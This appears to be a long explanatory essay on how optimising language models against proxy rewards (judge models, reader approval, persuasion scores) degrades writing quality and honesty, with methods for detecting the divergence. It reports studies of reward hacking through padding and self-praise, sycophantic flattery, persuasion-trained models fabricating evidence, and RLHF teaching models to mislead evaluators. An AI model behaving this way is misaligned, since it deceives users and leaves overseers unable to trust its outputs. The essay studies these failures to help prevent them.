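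Fein and colleagues also tested their scorer on machine-written stories. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, had the scorer rank them, and asked 46 people to compare the top story with the bottom one. People chose the top story 57 percent of the time and the bottom one 41 percent, a small advantage for the first of 64 stories over the last. The best prompted judge did no better than chance. The stories may have been too similar for people to have a strong preference, or the scorer may have learned signs of quality that distinguish good from bad only in human-written stories.

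### Order, names and nonsense

*What is Good?* (2026), a study of what language models treat as literary quality, lists several known biases in model judges. Their verdicts can be affected by the order of the two texts, length, a resemblance to the judge's own writing, or a number or opinion that appears earlier in the prompt. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored pairs of texts and gave the first text the higher score about 60 percent of the time. Developers therefore commonly run each comparison in both orders.

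Authors' names also sway model judges, as Haverals and Martin found in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025) when they gave Queneau's bus stories to 13 language models. Removing the name may not be enough if the judge has seen the text before. The literary samples in *What is Good?* included the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and the model recognised where some of the samples came from, which may have raised their ratings. A judge's explanation may not reveal these influences, because models can give plausible reasons that played no part in their decisions.

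Judges can also miss much of what bothers people. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the expressions that professional writers had marked as novel. It scored about 41 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed expressions and false alarms, while random guessing scored about 10. GPT-5 and the writers still disagreed about many phrases.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared the scores of a model trained to rate writing quality with the number of faults that people had marked as "slop", the popular term for poor machine-written text. The scores accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in faults in news articles (a correlation of 0.48) and about 4 percent in a set of answers to search queries (0.19). Even when the researchers asked GPT-5 about each type of fault separately, most of its explanations concerned factual errors, jargon and clarity.

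Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for bad prose that a judge would rate highly. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes the tests, which covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig first asked the models to rate, out of ten, the literary quality of three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then repeated the test many times, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

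The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain version, even with reasoning turned on. The article doesn't give the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments the models were evaluating, which could raise or lower their verdicts.

This looks like extremal Goodhart. In ordinary fiction, a striking image or some atmosphere is probably a sign that the author took some care. Heilig's sentences contain far more of these signs than ordinary fiction does, and they still get high ratings. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified it to recognise them. If so, the change didn't remove the underlying weakness, because GPT-5.4 still rated other nonsense highly.

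Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that such prose can bypass a model's judgement, but doubted that people are "so very different". Good evidence supports his doubt. People rate a saying as more accurate when it rhymes, and a claim as truer when they have just solved an anagram in it.

A reward based on one model repeats the same mistake in every comparison. A panel of readers has this problem to a lesser degree, because readers have different weaknesses and a trick that works on one will often annoy another. Shevlin made a related point when he called work with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", giving the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

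### Better judges, worse writers

Raychev and colleagues tested whether the judges that are best at comparing stories also train the best writers. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the gold evaluator, in this case the 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. It relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on its choices. Some smaller judges answered A or B immediately, and others reasoned first.

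Each judge's preferences were then used to train a story-writing model with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The writing model produces two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. Training makes the winning story more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original model. The updated model writes the next pair, so the stories change as training goes on.

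On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator 83.2 percent of the time, up from 60.0 percent before training. It learned by generating its own reasoning and being rewarded when its verdict was right. A judge of the same size trained to copy a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7 percent, which may help explain why reasoning did badly in *LitBench*.

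The ranking changed when the judges supplied the reward. With a judge and writer of 4 billion parameters each, the writer trained with the answer-only judge reached a peak gold rating of 961. The writer trained with the reasoning judge reached 803 at step 320 but fell to 501 by step 460. Meanwhile, the reasoning judge's own rating of the stories rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The two evaluators' scales are separate, so 1,972 can't be compared with 501, but changes within each scale can be converted to win rates. The gold evaluator's ratings imply that the writer from step 320 would beat the writer from step 460 in about 85 percent of comparisons, while the reasoning judge's ratings imply that the later writer would win about 72 percent of the time. The exact size of the fall in the gold rating is uncertain,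 since it was still 577 only ten steps before the end.

Raychev and colleagues ran the same comparison with eight combinations of judge and writer sizes. The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of them, by clear margins in five. The exception involved the smallest writer. Similarly, one reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 steps of its training to 82.3 percent after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer.

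Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. The effect of writer size was less simple. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest writer reached the highest peak, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320. Gao and colleagues found that larger models did not over-optimise sooner, but they measured progress by KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger model may move further in each step.

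The main weakness of the experiment is the gold evaluator. It was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and the researchers did not check whether people agreed with its judgements of the machine-written stories produced late in training. It also belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and answers without reasoning, so the answer-only judges may have done well partly because their preferences were similar to its own. Another Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from each side and chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results.

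The higher-rated writer's stories also had a fault that the judge couldn't detect. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, 94 percent of them at the peak opened with the same line. Anyone reading a dozen would notice, but a judge that sees two stories at a time can't penalise a line for appearing in thousands of others.

These doubts weaken the case that answer-only judges train better writers by human standards. They weaken the finding about accuracy less, because the researchers used the same gold evaluator to measure the judges' accuracy and to rate the resulting stories.

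### Why accuracy doesn't carry over to training

The accuracy test uses a fixed set of pairs of human-written stories. In training, the judge compares stories written by the model being trained, which become less like the human-written ones as training proceeds. A judge that picks correctly in 83 percent of the test pairs can be much less reliable on the model's stories.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while the effect of a mistake in training depends on the pair. Let Δ measure how far training has moved the writer towards the better story of a pair and away from the worse one. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x), the S-shaped function that turned score differences into chances above. DPO adjusts the writer to reduce a loss, which is

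−log σ(βΔ) after a correct verdict

−log σ(−βΔ) after a wrong verdict

Here β is a fixed number that sets how closely the method holds the writer to the original model. As Δ grows, the first loss changes at a rate of −βσ(−βΔ) and the second at a rate of βσ(βΔ). These rates differ by β, because σ(βΔ) + σ(−βΔ) = 1. The gradient of Δ is the direction in which the writer's parameters would have to move to favour the better story, and a wrong verdict changes the update by β times this gradient in the opposite direction. Because the gradient differs from pair to pair, mistakes on unrelated pairs partly cancel out, while mistakes that share a cause add up.

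Two hypothetical judges compare pairs of human-written stories. The first picks the worse story in 20 percent of pairs, at random. The second always picks the better story unless exactly one of the two opens with rain, in which case it picks that one. If 10 percent of stories open with rain, and a rainy opening has nothing to do with quality, 18 percent of pairs contain exactly one such story. The second judge is wrong in half of those pairs, so its accuracy is 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for the first.

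When they train a writer, the careless judge's mistakes favour no particular kind of story, so its correct verdicts prevail. The other judge rewards rain every time it has the chance, and rain becomes more common:

| Stories that open with rain | Pairs with exactly one rainy story | Accuracy of the rain-loving judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 18% | 91% |

Halfway through, this judge is less accurate than the careless one, and half of all pairs only train the writer to mention rain. Its accuracy then recovers because few mixed pairs are left. Measuring accuracy only at the beginning and the end would give 91 percent both times, even though nine stories in ten open the same way by the end.

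The judge also affects which pairs are used for training. Raychev and colleagues discarded a pair if the judge's preference changed when the order was reversed, so two equally accurate judges could leave the writing model with different training data. The researchers don't have the pair-by-pair records that would show which of these effects caused the decline. A developer with several candidate judges can train a small writing model with each and compare the stories, rather than relying on accuracy alone.

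### Padding and self-praise

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba found another case in which training with the more accurate judge produced the worse writer. They trained Qwen3-32B to write, mostly in Chinese, with two kinds of reward. The *scalar* reward model, trained on about 200,000 preferences, gave each text a single number. The *pairwise* judge read two texts, wrote principles suited to the request, criticised both and gave each a score from 0 to 10. It was trained on about 10,000 selected pairs.

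For each request, the writer produces a group of responses, and the training method picks one at random as the reference for the pairwise judge. Every other response earns +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 if not. The method skips a request if almost all the responses win or almost all lose, since such a group shows little about which responses are better.

| | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
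|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of creative texts | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Average length of the trained model's responses | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of explanation and self-praise | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on the team's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |

The explanation and self-praise were passages arguing that a response met the request perfectly, sometimes when it didn't. They made up 22 percent of the average length under the scalar reward and 4 percent under the pairwise reward. If a reward model treats such passages as evidence of quality, adding them is an easy way to raise the score, because praising a poem takes less skill than improving it.

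The pairwise method may have resisted this partly because it ignores the size of a win. A response that gets a very high score through a trick still receives only +1, the same as one that narrowly beats the reference. The scalar method gives a response more reward the further it scores above the rest of its group. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two methods also differed in their judges, training data and update rules.

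The scalar-trained model padded its work, and eventually some of its responses turned into gibberish. It still had the highest WritingBench score of all the models in the comparison, above DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's finished chatbot. The team's own test gave it a low score, but that test also relied on a reward model, which the team had trained on human judgements of similar texts.

People compared only the models that started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, where the scalar reward did less damage. Across 166 requests, they preferred the pairwise-trained model 28 times and the scalar-trained model 18 times, and called the other 120 a tie. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

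*Writing-Zero* and the Reddit experiment therefore conflict on whether a judge should reason. The judge that wrote a critique was the better reward in *Writing-Zero*, while judges that answered immediately usually did better for Raychev and colleagues. In both cases, though, a developer who picked the more accurate judge on fixed pairs would have ended up with the lower-rated writer.

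## Writing meant to convince or reassure

A story-writing model with a poor judge produces dull stories. Advertisements, campaign leaflets and personal advice can do more harm, because the usual judge is the reader whose mind or mood the writer wants to change. The writer counts sales, votes, changed opinions or contented users as proxies for the goal, which is for readers to end up right or better off. A lender can count within a week how many people took out a loan after reading its leaflet, but would have to follow them for two years to find out whether the loan helped them.

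### Cookery and medicine

Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue about public speaking, contains a very old version of this worry. Socrates argues that two genuine arts look after the body, gymnastic and medicine, and that two more look after the soul, legislation and justice (chiefly the work of the courts). Each has an imitation that aims at pleasure. Self-adornment gives people the look of health without the exercise, and cookery offers whatever tastes best while pretending to know which foods are good for the body. In the same way, sophistry imitates legislation and rhetoric imitates justice. Socrates puts part of this as a proportion, like a geometer:

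rhetoric : justice = cookery : medicine

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that a courtroom speech is made to please the jury, much as a dish is made to please the person eating it. He adds that if a doctor and a cook had to compete before children over which of them understood food, the doctor would starve.

Plato also complains that a cook produces pleasure without investigating its nature or cause, whereas a doctor has studied the patient and can explain the treatment. This complaint is now dated, because a company that tests its advertisements in randomised trials knows a good deal about why they work. But that knowledge doesn't make the advertisements better for the people who read them.

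The classical defence of rhetoric is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which argues that rhetoric is useful because true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". If a court decides wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly, so an honest doctor should learn to speak as well as the cook. This defence depends on the audience's ability to recognise the truth, and Aristotle thinks people have a good enough natural instinct for truth and usually reach it. He accepts that people can misuse rhetoric, but replies that they can misuse almost any good thing, including strength and wealth.

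Part of this disagreement is empirical. Researchers can now have the same language model write arguments for a true conclusion and a false one, and see whether the argument for the true one is more convincing.

### Flattering advice

Plato calls all four imitations flattery. Chatbots also flatter in the everyday sense, by agreeing with users or praising them too much, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

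*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case selected, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

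In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

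So the rating rose while a plausible measure of the goal fell. The measure isn't perfect, because some of these people may have had nothing to apologise for. But the flattering answers also mentioned the other person less often and discussed their point of view less. A user can't easily notice this omission, particularly if they were already thinking mainly about their own side.

Some users seem to know what they are choosing. When *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave people a choice of chatbots, most chose the flattering one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. If someone only wants comfort, their satisfaction is good evidence that they got it. But votes don't record why people cast them, so a reward model trained on these choices will learn from a vote for comfort as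 if it were a vote for sound advice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

### More claims, true and false

The facts in a text matter more when the aim is to change someone's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

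Another model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. In a sample, its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

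The researchers also used a form of best-of-n. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table compares this with other changes:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
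| Ten times the initial training computation, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Choosing open models' replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Telling models to argue with facts | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |

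Models with more initial training were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they knew more true things to say. But persuasion rose while accuracy fell when the researchers selected replies for their effect on opinion or told a model to pack in facts. The instruction to pack in facts reduced the share of accurate claims made by the March version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent.

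The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model with ten solid facts about an issue will add weaker ones if it has to produce twenty-five.

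*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives more evidence that volume matters. The researchers compared newer models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had each done about eight hours of paid research on the issues. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

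In this follow-up, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so it is no more reliable here than the feeling of clarity.

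Measuring opinions straight after a conversation also overstates how many people have changed their minds permanently. Among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different life stories, who chose between two texts at a time and commented on them. Training made the models more likely to produce the winning texts and, in one version, also taught them to predict the readers' comments.

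The gains were modest. The trained models won at most 57.5 percent of comparisons with their original versions. The improvement also held with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harm. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in one model's news posts. The absolute rates give a better idea of the scale. These are for the version that also learned from the comments:

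| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, they made errors, some small enough for a reader to miss. One pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

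Five of the six rates went up, but Llama's news posts became more accurate. The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, sex, education and income instead of by life story. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by an average of 18 percent of its starting rate, but disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average. Competing for an audience therefore tends to make these models less honest, though how much depends on the task and the audience.

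*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) later found a much larger effect, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

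The smaller of the two main prosecutor models moved a stubborn juror from 10 percent to an average of about 59 percent before training and 96 percent after 100 steps. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a murder case arising from a ghost scare in Hammersmith, for example, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

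Wei and colleagues found that larger shifts in the juror's opinion were associated with logical argument, as well as with fabrication, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to change their mind. The reward was the same whichever method produced the shift. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained models in similar games, and its case studies suggest that the models improved by stressing causes, anticipating objections and handling weak evidence more carefully, all of which would also help an honest advocate.

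How hard the audience is to convince may partly determine which methods training favours. The trained prosecutor fabricated evidence in nearly all trials against the stubborn juror and in 73 percent of trials against a neutral one. An invented fact can still earn a reward when the honest case isn't enough to win. These jurors were models, though, and a real juror would also hear from the defence.

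In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each result. People approved more of the results after the models were trained with RLHF, but the results were not correct more often.

They also tried rewarding only correct answers. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the explanations, so readers were often unsure about answers that were right. The model was like Aristotle's doctor, who knows the treatment but can't explain it. A writer who wants readers to believe something true has to work on both the answer and the explanation, and approval alone doesn't show which has improved.

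The problem is easy to see in references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that checking is the only way to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that developers who collect preference data usually skip this expensive step.

### Whether facts make persuasion fair

In the political experiments, facts changed more minds than stories or moral appeals did, which a defender of persuasive AI might find reassuring. Persuading people with evidence is normally respectable, and it may leave them better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible, but note that it depends on whether the facts are accurate, whether people can absorb so many of them, and what they would have read or heard otherwise. Political advocacy by humans is often misleading too, and some of the tested models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

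The 2025 figures show what a participant might have gained and lost. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions there were 22.1 claims, and 29.7 percent were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives a rough count:

| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conditions | 15.5 | 6.6 |

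Participants in the most persuasive conditions heard about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones, and probably couldn't tell them apart.

Even accurate claims wouldn't settle whether people ended up right, because most political questions have no agreed answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore used conspiracy theories, and a fact-check rated 91 percent of the ones in their first three experiments as false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. In the first three experiments, that model was a version of GPT-4o:

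| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The top two rows are evidence against Aristotle's claim. The model was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and participants even rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against it.

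The third row is closer to what Aristotle expected. Once the model had to be accurate, its power to promote the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its power to refute them hardly changed. This was partly because in about 15 percent of conversations it did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. The truth seems to have an advantage when something stops the persuader from making facts up, but the participants' own instincts did not prevent this.

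Participants' instincts were still of some use. With the unrestricted model, 16 percent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory greatly changed what they said they would share, while arguments in favour had little effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when a false post could damage their reputation.

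Accurate claims can also support a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims for a theory were most accurate. The model could present suggestive facts without the context that explained them, which is known as *paltering*. The lender whose article covered everything except the fees was also paltering.

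Developers can build models that resist instructions to mislead. The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, and three of them promoted the theories effectively. The other, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

Persuasion can be defended as fair under conditions that a writer can check. If the conclusion is open to revision, looking for better evidence can make a text both more accurate and more convincing. But when the conclusion is fixed and the evidence is thin, further gains in persuasion tend to come from padding, omission or invention, especially if readers can't check the claims. A lender's leaflet, for example, has the fixed conclusion that people should take out the loan. If a new version gets more readers to sign up but fewer can work out what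 the loan will cost, it has become more persuasive but worse for them.

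## Testing whether quality has kept up, and tracing the cause

A lender will see extra sign-ups in its accounts, but it will find out that fewer readers understand the loan only if it tests them. Anyone who revises a text to raise a rating also needs a separate test of quality. They can score successive versions on both the proxy (here, the rating) and a *held-out measure*, a test of the goal that nobody has used as a target. The version to find is the last one before the held-out measure stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising.

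### Scoring each version twice

For the compound-interest article, a test can be as short as two questions, with a calculator allowed:

- You borrow £500 at 3 percent a month and repay nothing for a year. How much do you owe?
- You want to borrow £1,000 for a year. One lender charges 2 percent a month and another charges 25 percent a year. Which loan is cheaper?

The answer to the first question is about £713. A reader who multiplies 3 percent by 12 gets £680, so that answer shows which mistake they made. On the second question, the same reader works out 24 percent for the monthly loan and picks it, although it costs £268 and the other costs £250. Neither loan is in the article, so nobody can copy the answers. The second question also requires a decision, as real borrowing does. But half of all guessers will get it right, so a reader should pass only by answering both questions correctly.

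Suppose the writer revises the article eight times to raise its satisfaction rating. At five points along the way, 100 new readers rate the current version and then take the test. The results are invented:

| Rounds of revision | Average satisfaction (out of 7) | Readers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 2 | 4.9 | 55% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 62% |
| 6 | 5.7 | 58% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 47% |

Satisfaction and understanding seem to diverge after the fourth round. With 100 readers, the standard error is about 5 points for each pass rate and about 7 for the difference between two. The drop from 62 to 58 percent could easily be chance, but the drop to 47 percent probably isn't.

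If the writer publishes the fourth version because it has the highest pass rate, the test has become a target too, although choosing among five versions optimises for it only weakly. Even if all five versions taught equally well, the best result would be about 6 points above the true pass rate by luck. The writer should therefore test the chosen version on new readers, with new loans in the questions, before trusting the 62 percent figure.

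Developers can do the same with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot using one reward model and scored its answers with both.

That arrangement catches *overfitting* well, where a model does well on the examples it learned from and worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, where the model gets better at what the proxy measures, even on new examples. Two reward models trained on the same raters' choices share those raters' mistakes. A held-out measure therefore has to be of a different kind from the proxy, such as an arithmetic test when the proxy is a satisfaction rating. The developers of Olmo 3, an open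 model, used such a measure when they chose to release the checkpoint that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those that did best on chat tests scored by a model judge.

### How many comparisons are enough

When a goal has no answer key, the best available test is to ask suitable judges which of two versions serves it better. These tests are often too small. If judges prefer the new version 60 percent of the time, a writer needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

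If the judges had no preference, the share choosing the new version in n comparisons would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). The result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 0.5. With a true preference of 60 percent, the share varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.24/n), and it will clear the threshold 80 percent of the time if 0.6 lies 0.84 of these standard deviations beyond it. The gap of 0.1 therefore has to cover both distances:

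0.1 = 1.96√(0.25/n) + 0.84√(0.24/n)

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 |
| 60:40 | 194 |
| 55:45 | 783 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. These figures leave out ties. Only 46 of the 166 human comparisons that Jia and colleagues collected gave a preference, and a 60:40 split would be detected with 46 preferences about a quarter of the time. At that rate of ties, getting 194 preferences would take about 700 comparisons.

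The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but verdicts from the same judge partly reflect that judge's taste. If each judge makes m comparisons and the correlation between verdicts by the same judge is ρ, the writer has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten comparisons per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the writer needs 369 comparisons from 37 judges.

The arithmetic test needs even more people, because a reader who has learned from one version can't provide a fair test of another. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50 to 60 percent takes about 388 readers for each version. With fewer readers, a writer can still find large differences, but 20 readers are too few to show that two versions teach equally well.

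### A rolling correlation as a warning

Training a model produces thousands of scored answers, and a developer can use them to watch for trouble between checkpoints. A *rolling correlation* takes the most recent answers, calculates how closely their proxy scores and true scores rise and fall together, then moves the window forward and repeats:

rolling correlation at time t = correlation of proxy and true scores from t − W to t

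Here W is the length of the window. A value near 1 means higher proxy scores still go with better answers. A value near 0 means the scores no longer indicate which answers are better, and a negative value means higher scores go with worse answers.

In the simple example of the writer with ten hours to divide between checking and polishing, quality peaked at five hours of polishing, while satisfaction kept rising.

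| Hours of polish in the window | Correlation of satisfaction and quality |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.06 |
| 7, 8, 9 | −0.97 |

Real scores are much noisier. In a window of 25 answers, two unrelated scores will often show a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction, so the window needs to be long. A correlation near zero can also be harmless, since it will appear whenever recent answers are all about equally good.

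Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked the correlation between proxy score and correctness while training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately chose a bad proxy, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. The share of correct answers on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent.

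After training, the share of the model's replies with a usable answer fell from 90 to 10.9 percent, because the replies grew until they filled the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of one) and left no room for the required final line with "yes" or "no". The model was right on 65.7 percent of the questions it did answer, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but it answered only about 35, too few to show that it had kept its ability.

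The experiment also shows how a held-out measure can fail. The true score was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero. The figures above imply that the average true score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, while the share of correct answers fell by six-sevenths. A developer watching only the average could easily have missed the drop in correct answers. The compound-interest test avoids this problem if a blank answer counts as a fail.

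### Satisfied authors and altered essays

Authors can be satisfied with a text that no longer expresses what they meant. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. About half of the 55 used it heavily, and these heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied.

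Neither satisfaction nor voice covers whether an essay takes a side. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without the model. GPT-4o classified the essays. The random assignment can't show that the model caused the neutrality, because people chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view about money may have been happier to let it write.

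The second part of the study avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three small commercial models and compared the results with the students' revisions. They turned each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that essays with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

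This happened even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model, editing for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is the opposite claim and no longer supports the conclusion. An author who skims the new version for flow could easily approve it.

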